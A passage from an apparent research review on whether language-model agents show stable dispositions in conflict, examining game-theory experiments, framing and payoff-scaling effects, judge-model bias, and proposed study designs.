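A scripted opponent solves this problem. One script might open by demanding £70,000, repeat the demand twice, and then lower it by £5,000 whenever the agent lowers its own. Another might begin by asking what the agent needs. *Simulating Dispute Mediation with LLM-Based Agents for Legal Research* similarly kept disputants to fixed strategies to isolate each strategy's effect. In simulated disputes over resources, the success rate was 90 per cent with a collaborating strategy and 1 per cent with a competing one. With a gap that large, accidental differences between opponents could easily hide differences between the agents being tested. A script may have no sensible reply to an unexpected proposal. The experimenter can let a language model phrase the opponent's messages, as long as fixed rules choose its moves.

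Every agent should face every dispute, and the disputes should cover every combination of subject, counterpart and power. In Tables 1 and 2, the budget dispute was always with a colleague and the delivery dispute always with a client, so nobody could tell whether agent A was reacting to the money or to the colleague. Combining three subjects (a budget, a delivery date and a price), two kinds of counterpart (a colleague or a client) and two levels of power (whether or not the counterpart can overrule the agent) gives twelve disputes, which would make it possible to separate these effects.

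Each dispute also needs several wordings. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) requires variants of a prompt to keep the same task, inserted content, answer format, reasoning level and scoring method. For conflict, this means that the amounts, deadlines and alternatives must not change. With 12 agents, 12 disputes, 4 wordings and 10 runs of each, testing against one scripted opponent takes 5,760 runs. Each agent then has 40 runs per dispute, which reduces the random error in a rate near 50 per cent to about 8 points, though differences between wordings can add to this.

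The experimenter should keep the harness fixed, including the tools, turn limit and randomness setting, and clear each agent's memory between runs. If she wants to make a claim about the models themselves, she should repeat at least part of the study in a second harness.

The three views predict different results. On the trait view, differences between agents should account for much more of the variance than the interaction between agent and dispute. On the situational view, differences between disputes should account for most of the variance, and agents' rates in one dispute should be a poor guide to their ranking in the next. On the interactionist view, the interaction should be large and should recur with new runs and new wordings. A proper test would set aside a few combinations of subject, counterpart and power, and use the rest to predict how the agents behave in them.

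### Checking the judges

Researchers often use a language model to score transcripts, because reading 5,760 disputes by hand would take too long. The scores then depend partly on which model is the judge. In *Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026), seven models scored the same texts, and for one quality, 65.6 per cent of the variance came from the choice of model. About half of this came from some models consistently giving higher scores than others, which doesn't change the ranking of agents if a single model judges them all. The other half came from models disagreeing about particular texts, which can change the ranking. *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient* (2026) states a similar conclusion in its title.

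A judge model can also measure the wrong thing. In *Are LLM Agents Behaviorally Coherent?*, Mooney, Woldense and colleagues (2025) had pairs of agents discuss topics such as taxes and soft drinks. A judge model, calibrated with one example conversation for each score, rated their agreement from 1 to 5. Pairs that both liked something averaged about 4.8, but pairs that both disliked it averaged only about 2.6. Mooney and colleagues treat this as incoherent behaviour by the agents. It may be, but the same result could occur if the judge scored shared complaints about a drink as disagreement.

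The best protection is to rely on judges as little as possible. Software can record the amounts offered, the number of turns before the first concession and whether the agent walked away. For what software can't record, the experimenter can use several judges from different developers, remove anything that identifies the agent, and have people score a sample of every agent's transcripts. She can also include the judge in the variance calculation. *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025) does this for pupils, writing tasks and raters. With agents, disputes and judges, the variance likewise has seven components: one for each factor, one for each pair of factors, and one for the interaction of all three combined with noise. The component for agent and judge is the most important to check, because it is large when some judges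 favour particular agents.

### Related models and ceiling effects

Models from one developer often share training data and methods, so they are not independent cases. Zhao and colleagues' table of scores includes 18 models from OpenAI and 14 from Anthropic, and nearly all of the OpenAI models are less planful than average. A correlation across models could therefore come mainly from differences between a few developers. If 80 models come from ten families of eight, and scores within a family correlate at .5, the 80 models provide about as much information about the average model as 18 unrelated ones would (80/(1 + 7 × .5)).

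The same problem arises when two agents in a study play each other. Lore and Heydari calculated their margins of error by resampling whole games instead of individual players. An experimenter can resample whole families of models in the same way, and should also check whether the rank order holds within families, which matters to a company choosing between two models from one developer. Estimates from very few models are unreliable even if the models are independent. *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) estimated that the choice of model accounted for 4 per cent of the variance in one outcome and 49 per cent in another, but warned that six models were too few for precise figures.

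A ceiling effect occurs when a dispute is so easy to concede that almost every agent does so. The agents then can't be meaningfully ranked, so correlations with other disputes will be low even if the agents differ consistently elsewhere. Ceilings can also create interactions that exist only on the percentage scale. Suppose one agent concedes in 50 per cent of runs over a delivery date and another in 27 per cent. If the dispute is changed so that conceding means giving up less, and this multiplies both agents' odds of conceding by 20, their rates rise to 95 and 88 per cent. The gap shrinks from 23 points to 7, which the calculation would count as an interaction even though the change had the same effect on both agents' odds.

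Hardy and colleagues used log odds for this reason, and a conflict study should do the same. But no formula can rank agents that all concede every time, so it is better to test the disputes on a few agents first and adjust the stakes until most concession rates fall between about 20 and 80 per cent.

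## Does conduct in one kind of conflict predict conduct in another?

Testing whether conduct carries over requires putting the same agents through several kinds of conflict. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, did this with games instead of written disputes. In the experiment, 25 language models from seven developers played 38 standard games, including prisoner's dilemmas, auctions, trust games and bargaining games. The models made 826,990 decisions in 51,906 trials. Most games lasted ten rounds, and the prompt included this number from the start. The options had neutral names such as J and F, so a word like "cooperate" could not influence the choice.

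Sixteen of the models, mostly small and cheap, played each other, copies of themselves, and simple programs with fixed strategies, with five trials planned for each combination. The other nine, which cost far more to run, played only the fixed-strategy programs, with one trial of each combination.

### Cooperation rates

In the ten games that measured cooperation, rates ranged from 1.5 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic's four larger models fell between 69.0 and 71.5 per cent, and its two small ones, versions of Claude Haiku 4.5, were just below 40 per cent. OpenAI's eight models ranged from 1.5 to 53.7 per cent, and Google's six ranged from 8.3 to 56.8 per cent.

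Affonso concludes that the developer predicts cooperation better than anything else about a model, but supports this with averages and ranges and doesn't calculate how much of the variance the developer explains. A rough calculation from the published rates puts that share at about 36 per cent among the 20 models from these three developers. The developer clearly matters, but most of the variation is between models from the same company, and only Anthropic's larger models form a tight group.

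The published figures also include how much each model's cooperation varied from trial to trial. If every model is weighted equally, differences between the 25 models account for about 30 per cent of the variance across trials. The summary figures don't separate the other 70 per cent, which comes from the games, the opponents, their interactions with the model, and chance. So knowing which model is playing helps a buyer a good deal, but the buyer still can't predict a particular game very well.

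All these rates come from one bare presentation of the games. Affonso planned to vary the cover story, the stated goal and the personality prompt, but did not run those checks at scale. Such variations might well have changed the order. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) reports that translating a prompt sometimes shifts cooperation about as much as switching models does.

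### From cooperation to bargaining

Affonso reports that uncooperative models do not bargain harder than cooperative ones. In one of the bargaining games, the Nash demand game, two players each claim part of 100 tokens at the same time. If the claims total 100 or less, both players get what they claimed. Otherwise, neither gets anything. When models bargained with each other, their average demands were between 32 and 51 per cent of the total, and cooperative models did not demand less than others. Affonso infers that cooperativeness and aggressiveness in negotiation are separate dimensions.

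If cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma is independent of how much an agent claims from a fixed sum, that counts against a single tendency to give way. It would also help distinguish collaborating from accommodating, which look the same in the prisoner's dilemma. An agent that cooperates because both sides profit has no reason to claim less than half of a fixed sum, whereas one that simply gives way does. Independence would therefore suggest that the cooperative models are closer to collaborators.

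But the evidence does not fully support this conclusion, and whether cooperation predicts bargaining remains open. Affonso describes the result in terms of a model that cooperates 70 per cent of the time, but no such model played in the matches that produced those demands. The most cooperative model in those matches, Gemini 3 Flash, cooperated 56.8 per cent of the time. The study does not report how strongly cooperation and demands were correlated. It does report that Anthropic's models claimed 32 to 41 per cent in the Nash demand game and that OpenAI's newest models claimed more, which would be expected if cooperative models demanded less. Models with quite different dispositions may also make similar demands because half is such an obvious share to claim.

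Trust games resemble the cooperation games more closely, and conduct carried over to them better, with one large exception. The first player sends some tokens, the experimenter triples them, and the second player decides how many to return. GPT-5 Nano scored .03 on an index of trust, while Claude Opus 4.5 scored .66. The exception was Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, which scored .59, above the Anthropic average, but cooperated only 19.9 per cent of the time. Across the seven developers' averages, trust and cooperation correlate at about .1 with Meta included and about .8 without it. Seven averages are too few to support either figure, but Llama's trust score was a poor predictor of its play in the other games.

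The game of chicken is closer to a confrontation. Two drivers head towards each other, and each can swerve or go straight. A driver who swerves alone loses face, but if neither swerves, they crash. Twenty of the 25 models scored below .09 on an index of how often they went straight. Eight of the 25 had cooperated less than 30 per cent of the time in the cooperation games, so at least three of those eight must have swerved nearly every time in chicken. A model that defects in most rounds of a prisoner's dilemma may therefore give way when standing firm could be disastrous. Similarly, some models that refuse unsafe requests still concede in disputes over resources.

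The models differed little in competitive games such as auctions, scoring between .28 and .38 on an index of competitiveness, so there was little difference that could carry over to other kinds of conflict. Some of these games have a well-known best strategy (in one type of auction, bidding exactly what the item is worth to you) and may therefore be strong situations, in which dispositions hardly matter.

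The study lacks a table of correlations between games, which would be the most direct evidence of whether conduct carries over from one to another. Affonso looked for common dimensions behind the models' scores in all the games and found that the first two explain about 35 per cent of the variation. This is not clear evidence of carry-over, because the scores for each game include several measures of the same behaviour, such as how varied a model's choices were and how often it made its most common choice. These measures would correlate within a game even if nothing carried over to the next.

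### Reciprocation and forgiveness

A model's cooperation rate depends partly on its opponents, because most models cooperate more with players who cooperate. Affonso therefore also calculated how often each model cooperates right after the other player has cooperated (reciprocation) and right after the other player has defected (forgiveness).

Table 5. Cooperation by six models in Affonso's cooperation games (per cent)

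| Model | All rounds | After cooperation | After defection | Round 9 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 71.5 | 92.8 | 4.5 | 55.6 | 56.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 69.0 | 88.7 | 8.8 | 60.9 | 32.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 56.2 | 77.5 | 2.8 | 54.1 | 0.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 53.7 | 72.2 | 1.5 | 47.1 | 1.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 8.3 | 12.5 | 6.1 | 5.5 | 1.0 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 1.5 | 2.1 | 1.0 | 1.3 | 0.5 |

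If the other player cooperated in a share q of the previous rounds, then after the first round

cooperation rate = q × reciprocation + (1 − q) × forgiveness

The formula helps adjust for the two models having faced different opponents. Claude Haiku 4.5 met many uncooperative models, and its opponents had cooperated in 50 per cent of the previous rounds. Claude Opus 4.6 played only the fixed strategies, and its opponents had cooperated in 72 per cent. Haiku's reciprocation was 68.5 per cent and its forgiveness 5.1 per cent, so the formula gives it a cooperation rate of about 37 per cent against its own opponents and 51 per cent against opponents that cooperate as often as Opus's did. The formula gives Opus 68 per cent. Nearly half of the gap between the two models is therefore associated with how their opponents behaved. The design does not explain all of that share, since some opponents cooperate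 only with players who cooperate first.

Affonso sorts models into types by how often they cooperate after the other player cooperates and after it defects. Strict reciprocators, such as Opus 4.6, cooperate more than 60 per cent of the time after cooperation and less than 10 per cent after defection. Grudge-holders, such as Gemini 3 Pro, also cooperate more than 60 per cent of the time after cooperation, but less than 3 per cent after defection. Unconditional defectors, such as GPT-5 Nano, cooperate less than 20 per cent of the time after cooperation and less than 10 per cent after defection. Other types include weaker reciprocators, as well as anti-reciprocators, which cooperate more after defection than after cooperation.

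Reciprocators differ from defectors by very large margins, so that broad distinction is solid. The finer division between strict reciprocators and grudge-holders is unreliable. Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 are classed as different types, although Gemini cooperated after about five of 181 defections and Claude after about nine of 222. GPT-4.1 meets the threshold for a grudge-holder, but the published table lists it as a strict reciprocator.

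"Grudge-holder" is also a misleading name, because the measure covers only a player's response to the previous round. A player using tit-for-tat cooperates at first and then copies the other player's previous move. It never cooperates right after a defection, so it would count as a grudge-holder, even though it goes back to cooperating once the other player does. To find a real grudge, an experimenter has to check how a player treats an opponent that defected some time ago but has since returned to cooperating.

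Llama 3.3 70B was the only anti-reciprocator, cooperating in 14.3 per cent of rounds after its opponent cooperated and 22.2 per cent after its opponent defected. It may have been responding to defection with more cooperation, but the figures pool all ten games, so the same result could arise if Llama did not respond to its opponents' moves and cooperated more in the games where opponents usually defect. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which an earlier model, Llama 3, reacted in nearly the opposite way, exploiting its opponents unless they always cooperated.

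Reactions as consistent as those of Claude Opus 4.6 may be fairly new. *Social preferences with unstable interactive reasoning* (Ou, Eikmans and colleagues, 2025) tested the public chatbots ChatGPT-4, Claude and Bard on trust games between November 2023 and January 2024. The chatbots' reactions to the other player seemed random rather than reproducible. The method may have contributed, because each chatbot had to play both sides of several games in one request and so had no independent opponent to react to.

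### Strategic fingerprints

Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, used a finer version of the same idea. Their "strategic fingerprint" is an if-then profile of how often a model cooperated after each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round: both players cooperated, both defected, only the model defected, or only the other player did.

The researchers ran seven tournaments of the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In most of them, two models competed with ten classic strategies such as tit-for-tat. Each tournament had five phases, and strategies that scored well got more copies in the next phase. After every round, the match had a fixed probability of ending, which the models were given.

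Table 6. Cooperation rates in three of Payne and Alloui-Cros's tournaments (per cent)

| Chance that the match ends after each round | GPT-4o mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 87.6 | 85.2 |
| 25 | 87.1 | 76.8 |
| 75 | 95.7 | 2.2 |

The collapse in Gemini's cooperation follows the incentives. Against an opponent that cooperates until the other player defects and then always defects, the better strategy depends on how long the match is likely to last. With a 10 per cent chance of ending after each round, a match lasts ten rounds on average, so steady cooperation earns 30 points (10 × 3) and steady defection earns 14 (5 + 9 × 1). With a 75 per cent chance, the average is one and a third rounds, so cooperation earns 4 points and defection earns 5.3. GPT-4o mini cooperated even more in the tournament where cooperation earned the fewest points, and none of its copies remained by the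 third phase.

GPT-4o mini's level of cooperation is therefore much more stable than Gemini's, while Gemini responds more sensibly to a real change. GPT-4o mini was the more cooperative of the two in all five tournaments that included both. Keeping the same order isn't a demanding test with only two models, though, and Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each tournament only once.

The models' patterns of cooperation partly carried over from one tournament to another. When the match had a 10 per cent chance of ending after each round, GPT-4o mini cooperated 15.5 per cent of the time after the other player alone had defected, and Gemini did so 3.4 per cent of the time. When the chance was 25 per cent, the rates were 18.5 and 1.7 per cent. But in another tournament with a 10 per cent chance of ending, played by three language models and two simple programs, GPT-4o mini cooperated 47.3 per cent of the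 time after the same outcome, about three times its earlier rate. Its choices therefore depend on more than the previous round, and a profile measured against one set of opponents may not hold for another.

Both models also appear in Affonso's study, where GPT-4o mini cooperated 50.3 per cent of the time and Gemini 2.5 Flash 28.5 per cent. These rates are far below those at the top of Table 6, as one might expect with different games, opponents and prompts. GPT-4o mini's rate is 37 points below its 87.6 per cent in that table, so the higher figure is not a fixed property of the model. The two models rank in the same order in both places, which is mild evidence that the ranking holds across experimenters.

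A profile is useful only if the agent also notices when the other side has changed. Singh, Radhakrishna and Gulwani (2025), in *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models*, matched models with 240 classic strategies and, in a second experiment, replaced the opponent's strategy halfway through. When a cooperative opponent began defecting, the models' cooperation dropped by about 20 per cent and then slowly recovered. This shows at least that the models were not committed to one move.

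The comparison with people is unreliable. It had ten human participants, and the text says in one place that the models adapted more slowly than people and in another that they adapted faster. The table gives 3.7 rounds for the models and 5.4 for people. The table also lists an average payoff of 4.25 for models that cooperated 81.4 per cent of the time against an unchanging opponent. If that means points per round, it is impossible under the stated rules, because the models would have averaged under 3.4 points even if the opponent had always cooperated.

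### The last round

Punishment is impossible in the last round of a game, so a player who cooperated only to keep the other side cooperating no longer has a reason to. Table 5 shows that models can differ greatly in the last round in ways an overall cooperation rate doesn't reveal. In round 9, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro cooperated at nearly the same rate, 55.6 and 54.1 per cent. In round 10, the last, Opus cooperated in 41 of 72 games and Gemini in none of 61. People usually cooperate in 10 to 20 per cent of last rounds.

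A company that watched both agents through nine orders with a supplier might conclude that they have the same cooperative disposition, but only one would still cooperate on the tenth and final order. The agents have different if-then profiles, which the first nine orders could not reveal because the agents differ only when an order is the last. Models from the same developer can also differ in this way. Claude Sonnet 4.5 cooperated at nearly the same overall rate as Opus 4.6, but its cooperation fell by almost 29 points in the last round.

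Affonso suggests that Opus treats cooperation as valuable in itself, partly because its written reasoning still mentioned fairness and mutual benefit in the last round. A simpler explanation, which Affonso partly acknowledges, is that Opus may not take into account that no one can retaliate after the last round. An agent that usually copies its opponent's previous move would keep cooperating with everyone who had just cooperated. Single-round games would help distinguish these explanations, because an agent that values cooperation should still cooperate, while one that relies on copying would have no previous move to copy. The distinction matters for the trait view because an agent that values cooperation is more likely to stay cooperative in a dispute that doesn't resemble a repeated game.

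### A new version under the same name

A company that bought "the small OpenAI model" year after year would not get a stable agent, even if every model had a perfectly stable disposition. In Affonso's study, the cooperation rate fell from 50.3 per cent for GPT-4o mini to 38.5 for GPT-4.1 Mini and 6.3 for GPT-5 Mini. Among Google's Flash models it rose, from 8.3 per cent for Gemini 2.0 to 28.5 for 2.5 and 56.8 for 3. All six models played the full set of opponents, so their rates can be compared fairly.

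GPT-4o mini defected 49.7 per cent of the time and GPT-5 Mini 93.7 per cent, an increase that is less than double but still very large for a company that expected continuity. Affonso describes the OpenAI decline in cooperation as 33-fold and warns that a company upgrading from GPT-4o mini to GPT-5 Mini would find that the new model defects 33 times as often. However, the 33-fold decline is from GPT-4o mini, which cooperated 50.3 per cent of the time, to GPT-5 Nano, a smaller model that cooperated 1.5 per cent of the time. For GPT-5 Mini, cooperation fell eightfold, and a fall in cooperation does not imply that defection rose by the same factor.

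The trends in the small models also don't extend to the larger ones, or from one developer to another. GPT-4.1 cooperated at 53.7 per cent, GPT-5.3 at 23.0 and GPT-5.4 at 48.4. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated at 56.2 per cent and its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro, at 35.7. Each of these rates comes from between 56 and 90 trials, compared with several hundred for most of the small models, but both drops and the rise with GPT-5.4 are too large for sampling error to explain easily. The rates for Anthropic's larger models barely changed between versions 4.5 and 4.6.

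*Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment* (2026) also found that individual models behaved fairly consistently but that successive models from one company could differ sharply. It tested them in centipede games, where players take turns deciding whether to end the game, and whoever ends it takes 75 per cent of the resource and leaves the other player 25 per cent. If neither player ended the game, both got nothing in one version and half each in the other. How often the models took the larger share depended more on the model than on the version of the game or the type of prompt. Behaviour changed suddenly between two successive OpenAI models, and the paper suggests that OpenAI may have been correcting for sycophancy.

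The two centipede games are very similar, so this result is only weak evidence that conduct carries over between kinds of conflict. It does suggest that a trait, where one exists, belongs to a particular version of a model. The purchasing manager would therefore have to repeat her tests whenever the developer replaced that version.

### When nearly every answer is collaborative

Models differed greatly in the games, but models of the same sort can look almost alike in written dilemmas. In *Pancasila-Dilemmas*, most models wrote mainly collaborating answers. The models may share a disposition to collaborate, or a ceiling effect may hide their differences.

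The prompt alone might explain part of this result, because it instructed the models to answer as an Indonesian citizen guided by Pancasila, the national ideology, whose five principles include unity and democracy guided by wisdom. That instruction favors solutions everyone can accept. The sorting may have contributed too, since a lenient judge model could count almost any constructive paragraph as collaborating.

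People's answers were more evenly spread than the models', but the two sets are not directly comparable because the people chose from four fixed options and the models wrote freely. In 92.3 per cent of the questions, the four options represented four different modes. When the models had to choose from the same options, the best ones picked the most popular human answer about 72 per cent of the time. Models may therefore differ from people more in what they write when they are free to satisfy everybody than in which course of action they favour.

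The models' answers were nearly uniform, but they did differ somewhat. GPT-5.4, Kimi K2.5 and Qwen3-Max leaned most strongly towards collaborating, while two models adapted to Indonesia or South-East Asia gave more avoiding and competing answers. These differences make a complete ceiling effect unlikely. But collaborating often accounted for over three quarters of a model's answers, which leaves little room to rank the models, and the ranking may change when collaborating requires a sacrifice. GPT-5.4 was among the most collaborative models in its written answers, but in Affonso's cooperation games it chose to cooperate slightly less than half the time and came tenth of 25.

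One model is not enough to show that the two kinds of test are unrelated. A better test would use rewritten dilemmas in which each model represents one side and the joint solution requires that side to give something up, such as a tenth of its budget. An experimenter could increase the concession step by step to see when each model stops collaborating and what it does then. If the models stopped at different points, and in the same order whether the dispute was over a budget or a delivery date, they would differ in a trait that the original answers did not reveal. If they all stopped at about the same point, the preference for collaborating would be a real default that they share.

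## Does the same conflict, described differently, get the same response?

The sharpest test of the trait view is to reword a dilemma while keeping its options and payoffs the same. If an agent gives way over a delivery date but holds out over a price, a trait theorist can reply that the stakes differed and the agent's disposition didn't. That reply fails when only the story has changed, because rewording doesn't give the agent a reason to stop collaborating, as making collaboration cost a tenth of the budget would.

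Dong, Kunievsky and Evans (2026) formalise the requirement in *Measuring Behavior Portability in Large Language Models* by dividing the description of a decision into x, everything that affects the payoffs, and z, everything else, such as whether the other player is called "Employee 47" or "Player A". An agent that cares only about the payoffs, and has a single best way to act for each x, must behave identically under any two descriptions with the same x. If its behaviour differs, it is responding to z.

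If one model behaves differently when the story changes, that is evidence only against level stability, since the story may shift every other model by a similar amount. A change of story that makes the least cooperative model the most cooperative is evidence against rank-order stability too.

### When a new story is a good reason to act differently

The usual defence of an agent that responds to a story is that the story gives information about how the other player is likely to act. Friends sharing something are probably more likely to cooperate than rival executives, and it is sensible to take that into account. How far this justifies a different response depends on the game. Suppose the other player cooperates with probability q and the possible payoffs are 5, 3, 1 and 0 points. In snowdrift, another name for chicken, the worst outcome is for both players to defect. In the stag hunt, mutual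 cooperation is best for both players, but cooperating alone is worst. In the prisoner's delight, cooperating is better whatever the other player does.

Table 7. Expected points in a single round

| Game | If you cooperate | If you defect | Cooperating earns more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 3q | 1 + 4q | never |
| Snowdrift | 1 + 2q | 5q | if q is below 1/3 |
| Stag hunt | 5q | 1 + 2q | if q is above 1/3 |
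| Prisoner's delight | 3 + 2q | q | always |

So an agent that cares only about its own points and expects friends to be more cooperative has a reason to cooperate more with them in the stag hunt and less in snowdrift. In the other two games, its expectations should make no difference.

A story can also indicate which norms apply. Many people think it is fine to drive a hard bargain with a supplier but not with a friend. An agent that shares this view faces a different problem in each story, even if the points are the same, so norms could justify cooperating with a friend in the prisoner's dilemma. But someone can find a norm to explain almost any change after the fact, so this version of the defence is convincing only if it predicts which stories will change behaviour, and in which direction.

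Expectations seem to explain most of the difference in how people play the Wall Street and Community games, but they may matter less to language models. Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, trained simple statistical models to extract an agent's estimate of hidden facts, such as its opponent's strategy, from the numbers inside three open models. Pushing those estimates towards particular beliefs changed the agents' actions only weakly. In about 95 per cent of games, the agents would have earned more by acting optimally on the estimates they already had. If a model's beliefs about its opponent have so little influence on its actions, a description that changes those beliefs shouldn't change its behaviour much either, and a large effect would need another explanation.

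### Executives and friends

In 2024 Nunzio Lorè and Babak Heydari published an experiment in which GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and LLaMa-2 played the four games in Table 7 under five different stories, 300 times for each combination of model, game and story. These models are now several generations old. In *Same Game, Different Story*, Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the results for two of the stories, a business meeting between chief executives and a conversation between friends aiming for a compromise. They ran no models and read the cooperation rates off the published charts, so their figures are approximate.

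Table 8. Cooperation rates with executives and with friends (per cent)

| Game | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | LLaMa-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 9 → 32 | 0 → 99 | 3 → 91 |
| Snowdrift | 13 → 34 | 0 → 99 | 14 → 93 |
| Stag hunt | 17 → 34 | 82 → 100 | 57 → 100 |
| Prisoner's delight | 19 → 43 | 100 → 100 | 86 → 100 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, GPT-4 was the least cooperative of the three models with executives and the most cooperative with friends, while the reverse was true of GPT-3.5. GPT-4 made the same shift in snowdrift. In the other two games, where the players' interests conflict less, the models' ranking barely changed. Three models are too few for a general conclusion, but it matters that the large changes came in the two games that most resemble a dispute.

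Expectations could explain the increases in the stag hunt but not those in snowdrift, where an agent that expects its friend to cooperate earns more by defecting. Norms could explain both. However, describing the friends as "aiming for a compromise" also states a goal, which the models may have followed as an instruction.

Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues summarise the effect with a robustness score. They first measure how far apart two distributions of actions, p and q, are, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

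D(p, q) = ½ KL(p‖m) + ½ KL(q‖m), with m = (p + q)/2

KL(p‖m) is the sum, over all actions a, of p(a) × log(p(a)/m(a)). The score of model M in game G is then

R(M, G) = 1 − (1/log 2) × max D(π_f, π_f′)

where π_f is the model's distribution of actions under framing f, and the maximum is over all pairs of framings. With only two framings there is just one pair. A score of 1 means that the model behaves identically in both stories, and 0 means that it always cooperates in one and always defects in the other. GPT-4 scores about 0.05 in the prisoner's dilemma. A model's overall score is its plain average across the games.

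The pooled score for the three models was 0.783, and cooperation was 30.7 percentage points higher with friends. Both figures understate the effect because Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues shrank every effect by 30 per cent to check that their conclusion would still hold. Without the shrinkage, the score is about 0.69 and the increase in cooperation is about 44 points.

A high score isn't necessarily good. GPT-3.5 had by far the highest of the three, at 0.967 after the shrinkage, because it seldom cooperated in either story, even in the prisoner's delight, where defecting always earns fewer points than cooperating.

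### Newer models

*GT-HarmBench* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 1,535 stories about AI risks. In one, a defence minister has to choose between limiting autonomous weapons and racing ahead while a rival state faces the same choice. Each model played against itself once per story. The researchers presented the games as a story alone, a story with numerical payoffs, or payoffs alone.

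Adding numbers to the stories made the models less likely to choose what was best for both sides combined. The share of such choices fell by 10.6 percentage points on average, and by 15 to 30 points for the GPT-5 family, Gemini 3 Flash and two small open models. It hardly changed for Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4o, Gemini 3 Pro and Llama 3.3 70B, and it rose for Grok 4.1 Fast. Interactionists expect models to differ like this in how sensitive they are to the same cue. Random variation is unlikely to explain the results, because repeated runs reproduced a model's most common choice 92 per cent of the time.

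Removing the story had a larger effect. Models cooperated in 47 per cent of the prisoner's dilemmas when they read only the story, but chose the self-interested option about 91 per cent of the time when they saw only the payoffs. The norms defence applies well to this result, because an arms race endangers people who are not players, and the payoffs leave them out.

These results also look very different from Affonso's, which came from bare games with neutral option names. In those games, Gemini 3 Flash cooperated 56.8 per cent of the time and GPT-5 Mini 6.3 per cent. In the prisoner's dilemma stories, Gemini 3 Flash cooperated 18 per cent of the time and GPT-5 Mini 66 per cent. Part of the reversal may come from the number of rounds, because each story is a single round, like the last round of Affonso's games, in which the larger Gemini 3 Pro never cooperated. But that can't explain why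 GPT-5 Mini cooperated about ten times as often in the stories, where nobody could reward it later. Claude Opus 4.5 was among the most cooperative models in both studies, so the ranking didn't change completely.

Dong and colleagues tested a wider range of wordings on older and smaller models, writing 40 descriptions of each of seven games without changing the payoffs. For each model, they used some of the descriptions to fit an equation that predicts its choices from the payoffs, then applied the equation to a description they had held back. They compared how well it predicted choices with how well an equation fitted to the held-back description did. The gap between the two runs from 0, when they predict equally well, to 1. Wording mattered most in games where a choice affected somebody else. The gap averaged .46 for public goods games, .48 for ultimatum games, and about .53 for dictator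 and trust games, compared with .05 for choices between lotteries.

The measure can also pick up small differences between the two sets of predictions, so a gap of .5 does not mean that half of the choices changed. When Dong and colleagues added the description as a predictor, it explained only about 8 per cent more of the variation in choices, and about 3 per cent more when the models reasoned step by step before answering. Step-by-step reasoning reduced the average gap from .37 to .33 but widened the gap in the ultimatum game, possibly because it allowed more reasoning about fairness.

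The cleanest rewording comes from *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026). The researchers told players in a prisoner's dilemma how similar they were to each other, then expressed the same information as a difference, so that an identical player was "0 per cent different". Gemini and GPT models behaved much as before. A Claude model that had been inconsistent now always defected, and Gemma, a smaller Google model, cooperated only with a player that was 0 per cent different. Both versions give the same facts about the other player, so these changes are hard to defend as responses to new information, although a writer who chooses the word "different" may be hinting at something.

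Rewording a scenario does not always change how models behave. In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025), describing a public goods game as a "community project initiative" did not significantly change how Llama 3.1 70B and o1-mini played, though the researchers ran the new version only once.

The largest effects of stories therefore come from old models. The strongest models in these story experiments date from late 2025, and the responses of several of them barely changed when numbers appeared. No comparable experiment seems to exist for the leading models of autumn 2026, so we can't assume that their responses vary as much as GPT-4's did.

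### Bigger numbers and other languages

Multiplying every payoff by the same positive number does not change which option is best, just as converting a price from pounds to pence doesn't make it higher. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* tested whether it changes how agents behave, using 12,000 pairs of agents. The main analysis covers 10,000 of these pairs, from five commercial models. Two copies of a model played ten rounds of a prisoner's dilemma and tried to keep their penalties low. Each player received a penalty of 2 if both cooperated and 6 if both defected. If only one cooperated, that player received 10 and the other received none. The researchers multiplied these penalties by ten numbers between 0.01 and 1,000.

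Table 9. Lowest and highest cooperation rates across the ten scales (per cent)

| Model | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37.1 | 45.2 |
| Qwen3 235B | 39.9 | 49.4 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.2 | 87.2 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 43.8 | 68.0 |
| Grok 4.20 | 27.4 | 91.0 |

Grok had both the lowest and the highest cooperation rate of the five models, so it must have been the least cooperative at one scale and the most cooperative at another. Gemini's lowest rate is just above the highest rates of GPT, Claude and Qwen, so it was more cooperative than those three at every scale. A buyer could have relied on Gemini's comparison with those three, but not on any comparison with Grok.

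The information defence mostly fails here, because a larger unit is not evidence about what the other player will do. It might still apply at the smallest scale, where the worst possible penalty was 0.1. The prompt also described a criminal interrogation and told each agent that it was either "cooperative" or "selfish", and this text stayed the same at every scale, so an agent might reasonably have given more weight to its role than to such small numbers. But that should push agents with the same role in roughly the same direction, and the models changed in different directions. At the two smallest scales, Claude and Gemini even cooperated more when told to be selfish than when told to be cooperative, while at the larger scales they cooperated less when told to be selfish. Most of the changes occurred when the penalties were small, so the models may instead handle fractions differently from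 whole numbers, but the design can't separate these explanations.

*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* found cooperation to be robust to changes in payoffs. This is compatible with the other result because the paper changed payoffs differently. It gave each player 3 or 7 extra points whenever the other cooperated, which left the gain from defecting unchanged.

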